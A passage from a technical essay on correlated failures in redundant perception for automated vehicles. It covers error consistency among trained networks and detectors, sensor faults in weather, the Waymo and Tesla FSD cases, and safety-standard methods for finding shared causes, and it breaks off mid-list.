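Larger networks show the same pattern. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Each copy had different random starting weights and received the images in a different order. They then counted how many copies classified each image correctly.

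A typical copy was right on about 76% of the images. If the copies erred independently, about 20 of the 27 would be right on most images. Instead, almost all were right on most images, and almost all were wrong on most of the others. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an image's difficulty is therefore usually close to 0 or 1. If it were exactly 0 or 1 for every image, then whenever one copy failed, any other copy would fail too.

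The copies also learned the images in nearly the same order. Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early in training the copies began to classify it correctly. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and a newer design, DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. The stronger networks first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

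Training on separate random parts of a collection hardly changed the order. This is consistent with the drop from 0.71 to 0.58 in the experiment on letters, because Hacohen and colleagues compared averages over many networks. Averaging smooths out the errors peculiar to one network and leaves the difficulty that all the networks share. Random parts of one collection also have roughly the same gaps. Two car companies that collect images in different countries might have different gaps, but neither experiment tested this.

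The common order depends on both the images and the learning method. It disappeared on some artificial images and when the researchers shuffled the labels. AdaBoost, a learning method that combines many simple classifiers, learned a set of photographs in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the neural networks' order. When AdaBoost used features from a pretrained neural network instead of raw pixels, the correlation fell to 0.05. These differences give designers some reason to look for other learning methods.

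Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 publicly available networks, all trained on ImageNet, with each other and with people. They tested unusual images, such as line drawings and photographs in which one object had the texture of another, so that neither people nor networks would get nearly everything right. The highest error consistency on the line drawings was 0.79, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different design family. Networks from the same family were more consistent on average, but consistency between families was also very high.

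People's errors were much less consistent with those of the networks. On the images with swapped textures, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but only 0.07 with people. Between two people, it was 0.33. Two classifiers can thus make almost independent errors on the same images if they work differently enough, but the layout of their layers was a poor guide to whether they did.

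### Different algorithms and different inputs

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) used models that differed more in method. He trained a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a support vector machine (which separates categories by a boundary) to read handwritten digits, using the same 60,000 images. On 10,000 new images, they made 109, 293 and 296 errors respectively.

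The neural network and the random forest were both wrong on 82 images, about 26 times as many as we would expect if their errors were independent. All three models were wrong on 66 images. With independent errors, we would expect about one such image in every ten tests of this size. Some of these digits may be illegible to anyone.

A majority vote was wrong on 193 images, more than the neural network alone. In the published counts, the vote corrected 20 of the network's errors, but the two weaker models were both wrong and outvoted the network on 104 images it had got right. If the three models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on only about 15 images.

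Three neural networks with different layers did better, with 109, 155 and 89 errors. All three were wrong on 29 images, and a majority vote would be wrong on 90, one more than the best network alone. On 2,520 Belgian traffic signs, a vote among networks of the same three designs would misread 149, compared with 130 for the best single network. Yet the least accurate network recognised all 45 stop signs, while the other two misread three and four. A weak model can therefore help recognise a particular object even if it would lower the overall accuracy of a vote.

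Machida also gave a single network altered copies of each image. Shifting a digit by two pixels corrected 39 of the network's 109 errors, while adding slight noise corrected only 16. None of the alterations helped with stop signs. The network misread the same three signs every time, and it misread 28 others when the images were rotated.

Different views of an object seem to help more than altered copies of one view. In another experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the five networks that read identical letters. Adding the five networks' probabilities gave 89% accuracy, while the best single network had 82%.

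To compare such different experiments, it helps to ask how much of the promised benefit a vote delivers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls this redundancy effectiveness: the share of the gain expected under independence that majority voting achieves. The paper applies it to programs written by AI, but the calculation works equally well for classifiers:

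| What differs between the models | Average error of one model | Error of majority vote | Error if independent | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, random start only (letters) | 9% | 8% | 0.6% | about 10% |
| Three learning algorithms (digits) | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.15% | 18% |
| Three network designs (digits) | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Five viewing angles (digits) | 25% | 18% | 10% | about 50% |

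The first and last rows use rounded figures, and the tasks differ in difficulty, so small differences mean little. (For the letters, Gottschalk and colleagues give an error of 4% under independence, which does not follow from their formula.) Still, the best remedy here gave about half the benefit an engineer would calculate by assuming independence.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

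Classifying a digit is much easier than finding every car and pedestrian in a street. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tests seven current detectors on images from a driving simulator. It calculates how often at least one detector in a group handles an object correctly, and how often all of them do. False detections also count as errors.

For a pair, these two percentages are enough for a rough estimate of error consistency if both detectors are about equally accurate:

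| Pair | At least one correct | Both correct | Error consistency (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 84.5% | 76.7% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 85.5% | 76.8% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 84.7% | 72.5% | 0.64 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 91.3% | 74.9% | 0.42 |
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9% | 67.8% | 0.20 |

The errors of two versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, overlap almost as much as the errors of one version used with two neighbouring cameras. Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs with different architectures cover more errors, and the FCOS and SSD pair supports this. But pairs of SSD with the three YOLO versions do no better than pairs within the YOLO family. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of network to extract features, yet their errors overlap less than those of YOLOv8n and SSD. An engineer who judged diversity by the names of the designs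 would therefore rank these pairs wrongly.

The experiment also reverses the apparent advantage of different inputs. Two different detectors with one camera covered 90.4% of cases, slightly more than one detector with five cameras. The cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart and all looked ahead, so they provided much less variety than the five angles on a digit. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the five-camera setup, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the central one.

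Coverage is only an upper limit on what a vote can achieve. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588, and the best combination tested, in a series of up to five detectors, reached 0.609. When the system accepted every detection from either FCOS or SSD, it scored 0.551, less than FCOS alone, because it also accepted both detectors' false alarms. Such a pair might still be useful in a car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, if passengers tolerate the extra braking.

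Measurements that isolate a shared pretrained network are scarcer. The clearest recent evidence concerns vision-language models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurred part of each picture to measure how sensitive the models' answers were to it. Pairs of models tended to err on the same questions when the blurring hardly affected either model's answers. Across six models and three tests, the average correlation between sensitivity scores was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families, though the difference almost vanished on one test. Because these are correlations between sensitivity scores and not between errors, they show only that related models share a weakness that often leads to errors.

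*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models from the same developer or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In its most extreme example, two Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, though one appears to be a version of the other with vision added. This figure measures how often the wrong answers match, which matters for a voter, but not how often both models are wrong.

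### Inputs designed to deceive

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model misclassify it. Researchers have known for more than a decade that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others, including models with different architectures or separate training data, so an attacker can fool a model without access to it.

An adversarial image made to fool one model can also fool another trained separately, which is evidence that the two models rely on some of the same fragile patterns. This transfer makes the attacker a common cause of failure, because one sticker on a stop sign may fool several networks at once. But it doesn't measure how often models fail together in ordinary traffic, because the attacker searches for images that a car would almost never encounter by chance. Attacks are also far from certain to transfer,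 and making a second model give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer.

Combining models can still help. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) presents a system that weights the votes of several models by safety, and reports that it is effective against adversarial inputs. Abrecht and colleagues name combining different sensors as another defence. A printed pattern that fools a camera network does not necessarily change the distances a lidar measures.

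### One program in a whole fleet

Copies of one program have identical training. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo installed a correction and then, in February 2024, recalled the software, which ran on 444 cars.

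Waymo attributed both collisions to prediction, the step that estimates where objects will move next. The pickup was not facing the way it was moving, and the software mispredicted its path. Waymo did not report that the cars had failed to detect the pickup. The case is therefore good evidence that identical software repeats a mistake, but not an example of two perception components missing the same object.

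A fleet also differs from a redundant system because its cars are not meant to catch each other's errors. Identical software does not change the average number of collisions, but it clusters them. Suppose that ten cars encounter each unusual object, and that the program fails on one object in ten. The fleet averages one collision per object, as it would if every car ran a different program with an independent 10% chance of failing. With identical software, however, the collisions come ten at a time, and one correction can prevent all of them.

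Some newer models choose their outputs partly at random, so identical copies may give different answers to the same image, but they can still make many of the same mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on 300 images of tangled paths, where the correct answer for each image was a sequence of eight colours. The error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs were both wrong, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases.

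### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares independently developed, road-ready detectors on the same real encounters. Such a comparison would need several detectors that differ in one respect at a time: the source of the training images, the pretrained network, the architecture or the sensor. For each pair of detectors, the researchers would record whether both, one or neither missed each object. They would also recheck by hand the labels of all joint misses and of a sample of objects that both detectors supposedly handled correctly, because a shared labelling rule can hide joint failures.

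*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the disagreement between a camera detector and a lidar detector on each object and relates it to the object's attributes. Disagreement alone isn't enough to identify shared mistakes, because two detectors that both miss a pedestrian are counted as agreeing.

The experiment would not need to be very large to rank the remedies. If two detectors each miss 1% of objects, 10,000 objects would produce about one joint miss under independence, 21 at an error consistency of 0.2, and 70 at 0.7. Learning whether error consistency falls as detectors improve would be harder, but an engineer needs to know this before applying the result to a better detector. In the study of language models, the more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, which is a reason for caution.

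## How lighting, weather, objects and shared hardware mislead several sensors at once

Training determines which scenes a network handles poorly, but the data it receives on a given trip depends on lighting, weather and the state of the car. Designers combine cameras, lidars and radars because they respond differently to most conditions. A camera records light already in the scene. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so it works in the dark. A radar sends out radio waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss.

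Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, review the literature on what disturbs each type of sensor. The table draws mainly on their review:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, glare | Washed-out image | Little effect | Little effect |
| Darkness | Dim, noisy image | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fog | Low contrast | Weak echoes, shorter range | Little effect |
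| Rain or falling snow | Drops on the lens, hidden objects | Weak echoes, false points | Some loss in heavy rain |
| Dirt, ice or water on the sensor's cover | Blocked or blurred view | Blind areas | Weaker signal |
| Highly reflective surroundings | Reflections | Missing or false points | Ghost objects |

Glare and darkness mostly affect cameras, but fog affects both cameras and lidar because its water droplets scatter visible light and laser light. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which an object's contrast with its background falls to 2% of its original value. At distance r, the remaining fraction of the contrast is exp(−σr), where σ = 3.912/V. A lidar pulse travels to the object and back, so the remaining fraction of its strength is exp(−2σr).

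In fog with 100 m visibility, a camera records a pedestrian 50 m away with 14% of the clear-air contrast, and the lidar echo has 2% of its clear-air strength. At 25 m, the figures are 38% and 14%. Possenti and colleagues use the formulas behind these figures to set the severity of simulated fog, not to predict how far a lidar can detect objects. Even so, the formulas show that the same fog density weakens both signals. Like glare, fog varies by degree, so a node that recorded only its presence or absence would understate how often both sensors miss the same object.

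Mobileye's argument that camera and lidar make opposite errors in fog is only partly reassuring, because fog also shortens the lidar's range, and the lidar misses any pedestrian beyond it. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) give a better reason for optimism in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*. They point out that fog blurs a camera image but mainly weakens a lidar's distant echoes, so each sensor may keep information that the other has lost. To exploit this, they trained a network to separate the features that camera and lidar share, such as an object's position and size, from those specific to one sensor. Corrupting the input changed the shared features only slightly, but small changes in a network's internal features don't show how often both sensors would miss a pedestrian.

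Dirt, ice and water on the sensors are a more general threat than fog because they can affect all three types. Spray from a lorry can cover every sensor on the front of a car within seconds. Using different wavelengths protects against this less than mounting the sensors apart and having good cleaning systems. Even so, mud that completely blocks a camera may only weaken a radar's signal.

### Objects that are hard for more than one sensor

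An object can be hard for several sensors to detect even in perfect weather. One example from BMW's framework is a stationary object, which radar and lidar may both miss. Radar measures speed directly, so a moving car is easy to pick out. A stopped car has the same speed as the guard rails and signs around it, so software that discards stationary echoes to avoid false alarms may discard the car too. Lidar software that uses movement to tell objects apart also has no movement to use when the car is stopped.

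Stationary obstacles affect joint misses in a similar way to glare. Suppose that 10% of obstacles are stationary, and that radar and lidar each miss 2% of these and 0.1% of moving obstacles. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both sensors miss the same obstacle 4.1 times in 100,000, compared with 0.84 times if their errors were independent across all obstacles. BMW's separate estimates for each hazardous situation account for this, but not for differences between stopped cars.

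In their example network for a lane partly blocked by a stopped car, Werling and colleagues connect the same three influences to the detection distances of camera, radar and lidar:

- the other car's sideways offset, which determines how much of it is visible,
- its orientation, which affects how much of the signal it reflects back,
- the automated car's own speed, which determines how far it travels while the software is still confirming a detection.

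They assume for simplicity that all three channels depend on these influences. This is plausible for speed, since any channel that needs time to confirm a detection will confirm it at a shorter distance when speed is high. It is less obvious for orientation, because turning a car weakens its radar echo but may expose more of its side to a camera.

Long trucks illustrate a different kind of dependence. Werling and colleagues note that their length can make them hard to track, and that the protection a car gives its occupants may differ in a collision with a truck. The type of vehicle is thus a shared cause of tracking errors and of injuries. In BMW's simplified collision model, the two vehicles stick together, and the speed of the automated car changes by

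collision speed × other vehicle's mass / combined mass.

A two-tonne car that hits another two-tonne car at 36 km/h changes speed by 18 km/h. If it hits an 18-tonne truck, its speed changes by 32 km/h. The truck's speed changes by only 4 km/h, so its driver is safer than a car driver would be.

In BMW's example data, 28% of the vehicles blocking the lane are trucks. Suppose the system fails to track one car in 1,000 and three trucks in 1,000, and that 10% of collisions with cars and 30% of those with trucks cause a serious injury. The true risk is then 32 serious injuries per 100,000 encounters. Multiplying the average tracking failure rate by the average injury rate would give 24, which is a quarter too low. Comparing the sensors would not reveal this error, because it arises after all of them have failed.

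### Shared clocks, speeds and lane estimates

Different types of sensors in a car can share a power supply, a clock or a computer. A power supply failure is the easiest to notice because data stop arriving. Faults that leave the data flowing are harder to detect.

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories by root cause:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | A cracked lens or an ageing laser |
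| Environmental | Fog, glare or mud on the sensor |
| Calibration | A sensor that no longer points where the software assumes |
| Software | A sensor's built-in program that delays, repeats or loses frames |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses |

The software category covers only the programs inside the sensors, not the learned perception components that receive their data.

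They argue that sensor fusion often relies on the sensors degrading independently and giving consistent measurements. This works reasonably well when the sun blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. It can fail for calibration, software and synergistic faults. A miscalibrated sensor still produces sharp, complete data, so a program that gives less weight to poor-looking data won't reduce the weight of its measurements. If a camera points one degree away from its assumed direction, the software places an object 50 m away almost 0.9 m too far to one side, which is enough to make a pedestrian in the car's path appear to be outside it.

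Frozen and delayed frames can look equally normal. A frozen camera may keep showing a clear picture of an empty road after a pedestrian has stepped onto it. Possenti and colleagues simulated delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for camera and lidar, and 0.25 to 2 seconds for their slower radar. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 13 m in 0.8 seconds. Checking for timestamp errors and repeated frames can expose many of these faults, but finding a calibration error requires comparing measurements across sensors.

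A faulty sensor that appears healthy does not always cause a common-cause failure. If only the camera is miscalibrated, a voter with separate camera, radar and lidar channels can still outvote it. The danger is greater when several channels share a clock or calibration reference, or when the car merges all the data before detecting objects. In a merged system, one sensor's fault can spoil the combined result, which is a cascading failure. The taxonomy classifies faults by origin, so it doesn't separate these cases. A fault it lists as affecting all sensors can occur in each type, but not necessarily in all of them at once.

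The accompanying software can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. It adds at most one fault to each frame and processes the three recordings separately, so an engineer simulating a shared clock error would have to schedule the same delay in all three. Possenti and colleagues illustrate the faults with pictures but do not test how they affect detectors. They also constructed the synergistic faults by combining single ones, so the list is useful for choosing what to test but not for estimating how common such combinations are.

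In the three-channel example of BMW's architecture, each channel uses the car's own speed to calculate a safe distance, and brakes only for objects that a separate lane estimate places in the car's path. These two shared inputs are easy to overlook because neither is an obstacle sensor. Werling and colleagues neglect the uncertainty in both to keep the example simple.

The speed reading depends on accurate wheel diameters. Suppose an error in the diameters makes the reading 10% too low at 60 km/h. Stopping at 7 m/s², as in BMW's example, takes about 20 m, but all three channels would allow only 16 m. They would all request braking about four metres too late, although each had detected the obstacle correctly.

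The lane estimate could be just as important. In another example, Werling and colleagues estimate that it fails once in 2,000 hours, based on 2,000 hours of driving without a failure. If each failure lasted ten seconds and made all three channels ignore the obstacle, a randomly timed encounter would fall during a failure about 1.4 times in a million, which exceeds the system's limit of 0.5 in a million for the stopped car. The real lane estimate is itself redundant and may be far more reliable than 2,000 hours of testing can show, but an engineer would need evidence for that before relying on the voter.

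In simulation, such errors can make collisions more likely once they have passed through the whole perception system. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and distorted the information that reached the driving software in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, objects placed at the wrong angle, phantom objects and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Objects that drifted along a line brought cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. Because the researchers altered the perception system's final output, the study measures the harm after redundancy has failed, not how often it fails.

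### Average scores and joint misses

Researchers often test detectors by corrupting camera images, lidar data or both. They usually measure performance with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its camera–lidar detector averaged 68.5 across 20 types of corruption, 8.55% below its score on clean data, which implies a clean score of about 75. BEVFusion, a well-established design, scored 7.2 points lower under corruption.

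*MambaFusion* reports large gains over earlier detectors when the sensors keep working despite corrupted data, but only modest gains when weather physically degrades camera and lidar together. The improvement was also larger for camera noise (8.4 points) than for lidar noise (4.5 points). According to the paper, this is because lidar's distance measurements can replace poor image data more easily than images can replace poor distance measurements. Overlapping sensors therefore may not substitute for each other equally well.

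Ding and colleagues test a wider range of sensor-data losses on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They reduce the lidar from 32 beams to as few as one, narrow its field of view from 360° to as little as 90°, and cut the number of cameras from six to as few as one. They also corrupt both inputs at once. They train their detector only on clean data, so it can't learn the test corruptions beforehand. They report that it is more accurate than recent alternatives on every type of corruption.

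One explanation for the weakness of earlier designs is that close merging lets a corrupted sensor interfere with a good one. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes how existing designs lose substantial accuracy when camera or lidar data are missing, corrupted or noisy, and adds a module that can handle the loss of either input. *SARFusion* (2026) proposes a detector that chooses between camera, lidar and merged data separately for each possible object. These designs are meant to prevent one sensor's failure from becoming the whole system's failure, which is valuable but addresses cascades more than common causes.

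Even a perfect record of these scores would not give a safety engineer the probability of a joint miss. Suppose that camera and lidar detectors, tested separately in fog, each find 800 of 1,000 pedestrians. The two results are compatible with very different outcomes:

| How the misses overlap | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Independent, given fog | 200 | 200 | 40 |
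| Complete overlap | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian would miss nobody in the first case and one pedestrian in five in the last. The fall in average accuracy shows that fog makes both detectors miss pedestrians, which is a good reason to draw an arrow from fog to each detector in a Bayesian network. But it does not show whether both detectors also miss the same pedestrians for other reasons, such as dark clothing or distance.

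Another limitation is that researchers choose how often each corruption appears in a test, and usually give every type equal weight. An average over 20 types is therefore a poor guide to performance on a route where fog is rare and low sun is common. Synthetic corruption can also remove the correlation between sensor errors that exists on the road. If a program adds fog to the camera image and random noise to the lidar data, the two disturbances may be unrelated, whereas real fog is thick in the same places for both sensors.

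### When the car does not notice that it cannot see

A car can limit the risk from weather that affects several sensors at once by detecting it and ending automated driving. In BMW's example, Werling and colleagues assume that the car monitors for extreme weather and component failures, and that it hands over to the driver or brings itself to a safe stop when it detects them. They can therefore treat extreme weather as highly improbable during the hazardous situation. This makes the safety calculation depend on the monitor, and whatever degrades the sensors may also mislead the monitor.

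In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) for this problem. FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires supervision and relies only on cameras. Tesla had started to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to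 the warning software might have affected three of the nine original crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. No recall appears to have followed by early December 2026.

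The case is good evidence that one condition can make perception and the warning about it fail at the same time. It is weaker evidence about redundant cameras, because NHTSA treats the cameras as one system and does not report how many of them the glare or dust affected. We also cannot tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails in poor visibility without knowing how often it worked in those conditions. Radar does not depend on visible light, but the case does not show that it would have prevented the crashes.

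A monitor needs its own source of information. Suppose a camera misses 20% of pedestrians in glare, and the monitor overlooks glare 5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the car keeps driving without detecting the pedestrian in 1% of encounters in glare. If the monitor uses the same images and overlooks glare only when the camera also misses the pedestrian, the figure rises to 5%, even though the monitor still detects 95% of glare.

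### Rain on the sensors and on the road

A condition that degrades perception can also make the resulting errors more dangerous. BMW's framework, for example, connects rain to both detection and braking. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop, not counting reaction time. If a wet road allows only 4.5 m/s², it needs 31 m.

Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters with an obstacle. The car detects the obstacle late, at 25 m, in one dry encounter in 1,000 and one wet encounter in 100. From 25 m it can stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. It therefore collides in 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 of encounters, or one in 1,000. An analyst who treated detection and grip as independent would multiply the overall rate of late detection, 0.19%, by the 10% of encounters on wet roads. That would give 0.19 collisions per 1,000 encounters, less than a fifth of the correct rate.

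Adding a radar would reduce the number of late detections but would not improve the grip. A car could also drive more slowly in rain to shorten its braking distance. At 45 km/h, it would need about 17 m to brake on the same wet road, and the late detections in this example would no longer cause collisions.

Werling and colleagues give a similar example, in which a fallback system is supposed to brake to a safe stop if the car loses control of its steering. If ice caused the loss of control, it also lengthens the stop. Steering and braking both need the tyres to grip the road, even if the two systems share no hardware or software.

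### Measuring independence between sensor types

Researchers could test how independent camera, lidar and radar are with the same kind of comparison as for separately trained detectors, using one channel for each sensor type. Developers of a detector that merges sensor inputs could run it on each input alone and record which objects it misses. The results would be only a first approximation for a system with separate channels, because a network trained to merge inputs may perform poorly when one is missing.

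The position of each object should come from a source other than the sensors being tested, such as a satellite receiver carried by a test pedestrian. If annotators mark objects by looking at the camera images and lidar points, they may overlook pedestrians that neither sensor recorded, which are the joint misses the experiment is meant to count.

The researchers would also have to measure visibility, rainfall, the sun's position and the dirt on each sensor. They could then compare the number of joint misses with the number expected if the sensors missed independently, first overall and then among encounters in similar conditions. If two sensors each miss 5% of pedestrians in a given density of fog, and their misses are independent, 2,000 encounters in that fog would produce about five joint misses. A count of 20 would be strong evidence of another shared cause, such as the pedestrian's clothing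 or a common timing fault.

Some of the necessary recordings already exist in Boreas, a dataset that includes camera, lidar and radar data from real rain and snow. Possenti and colleagues use Boreas for their illustrations and plan to compare their simulated faults with such recordings. Counting joint misses in Boreas would require detectors for all three sensors and reliable object positions, but no new driving. Rare combinations, such as a dirty radar cover in thick fog, would still require deliberate tests, with results weighted by how often each combination occurs on the road.

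## Can the shared causes be found?

Researchers must decide which conditions to record before they can compare joint misses in similar conditions. Analysts usually start the list by reasoning about possible causes, extend it with experiments and recorded data, and then test whether anything is missing.

### Checklists, standards and fault trees

The car industry usually looks for shared causes through dependent failure analysis. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) has a clause on this analysis and an annex with a framework for identifying dependent failures. The outcome matters because, as Werling and colleagues explain, a company may meet a requirement at level D, the strictest of ISO's four safety levels, with two elements developed to the more lenient level B, but only if the two are sufficiently independent.

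*DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, shows what such an analysis involves. Analysts go through the resources that two components share, such as libraries, memory and the operating system, then their shared inputs, the messages between them, and the ways one can disturb the other. If the design relies on diverse software, they also check whether the teams had the same tools, staff or even social and cultural background.

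The checklist has no entry for shared training images, pretrained networks or labelling rules, although its users may add their own. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies dependent failure analysis to neural networks. In its example, two networks use the same camera, so a corrupted image might make both fail. An analyst can find a shared camera in a wiring diagram, but no diagram shows a gap that two training sets have in common.

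Part 9 does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken, so it does not cover low sun. Werling and colleagues give the example of a driving system whose definition does not require it to slow down on bad roads. If that system ignores a pothole, it has not malfunctioned, and nobody will look for the reasons why it did so.

ISO 21448 fills this gap by requiring a search for triggering conditions. Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different triggering conditions can cause the same wrong output and may need different remedies. An analyst who has found one reason for a missed stop sign should therefore keep looking for others.

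The standard lists scene factors and suggests methods for finding more. Cause tree analysis works backwards from a hazard. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the 27-version experiment, examines how each control action could become unsafe. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) object in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the list is not exhaustive and that the standard offers no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

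ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to learned components. It covers the safety analysis of datasets, confidence in training frameworks and tools, and data collection after release. These are sensible places to look for causes that arise in training. However, ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for such varied and fast-changing technology, so each project has to build its own safety argument.

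Both documents are due to change. The 2018 edition of Part 9 still applies, but ISO marked it for revision in July 2024. Comments on a second working draft of its successor closed on March 3, 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February 2026.

An analyst also needs a way to record what the search finds. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller extends fault trees with "deficiencies", each of which combines a weakness with the condition that triggers it. He applied the method at Siemens to a small rover that uses ultrasonic sensors and a camera to avoid collisions. Engineers model each component separately, join the models, and search for combinations of faults and deficiencies that lead to a collision.

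Putting a weakness and its trigger into one event can hide a shared cause. If a camera's deficiency is "low contrast in fog" and a lidar's is "weak echoes in fog", the tree contains two unconnected events, although fog triggers both. Zeller acknowledges that separate elements are sometimes more suitable. He also lacks a method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies and suggests using Bayesian networks.

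Analysts may also leave out a component because they consider it harmless. ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure, and how easily people can control them, and it requires only ordinary quality management for the least risky combinations. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that teams often exclude components rated at this level from rigorous analysis. Their example is perception software that decides whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving. If it wrongly approves a road, drivers may let go of the wheel when they still need to steer. Whatever its own rating, such software can affect everything that depends on its decision.

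### Experiments on a test track

A desk search produces candidate causes, and track experiments such as BMW's factor screening can show which of them matter. The engineers keep the raw sensor data so that they can test later versions of the software on the same data.

The simulated comparison of 100 runs that change one factor at a time with 96 runs that cover all combinations shows why the plan of an experiment matters. Werling and colleagues code each factor as −1 for low and +1 for high, and generate the detection distances with the formula

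y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise.

Here x₁ is the other car's sideways offset, x₂ is its orientation and x₃ is the automated car's speed. Rain, the fourth factor, has no effect. Orientation and speed interact in the last term before the noise, so the effect of each depends on the other.

In the first plan, engineers measure the case with all four factors low 20 times, then raise each factor by itself and take 20 more measurements. In the second plan, a factorial design, they run each of the 16 combinations six times. Leaving aside noise, the formula implies these changes in y when a factor goes from low to high:

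| Factor | Low | High | Change found one at a time | Average change over all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 2 | 2 |
| Orientation | 0° | 30° | 0 | −4 |
| Speed | 8 m/s | 17 m/s | 10 | 6 |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | 0 | 0 |

Orientation shows no effect in the first plan because its two terms cancel at low speed. At high speed, turning the other car changes y by −8. The plan also overstates the average effect of speed, because it varies speed only while the other car is straight. The factorial design reveals the interaction. Its confidence intervals are also about a third narrower, despite four fewer runs, because each comparison uses all 96 runs instead of 40.

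The number of combinations doubles with every factor, so covering ten factors would take 1,024 combinations. Werling and colleagues therefore assume that only a few factors and simple interactions matter, and use algorithms to select the most informative combinations. Some combinations, such as rain in a tunnel, cannot be staged.

A small calculation supports BMW's rule of keeping weak factors that affect several redundant channels. Suppose a condition is present in 1% of encounters, and two channels each miss 3% of objects in that condition and 0.2% otherwise. Although the condition accounts for only 13% of each channel's misses, both channels miss the same object 1.3 times in 100,000, compared with 0.52 if their misses were independent.

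Track experiments are better at finding conditions that change typical performance than conditions that cause rare failures. If a condition makes a channel miss an object completely in 1% of cases, there is a 38% chance that 96 runs in that condition will include no such miss. Track experiments can also test only the factors that engineers have thought of.

### Searching recorded data

Adee and colleagues use failures on the road to suggest new factors. They began with a network that experts had drawn for a lidar detector, in which misses depended on influences such as occlusion, reflections and weather. They then took the following steps:

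1. Fill the network's tables from 80% of the recorded data.
2. For each object in the other 20%, look up the probability the network gives to what actually happened, such as a miss of a fully visible car.
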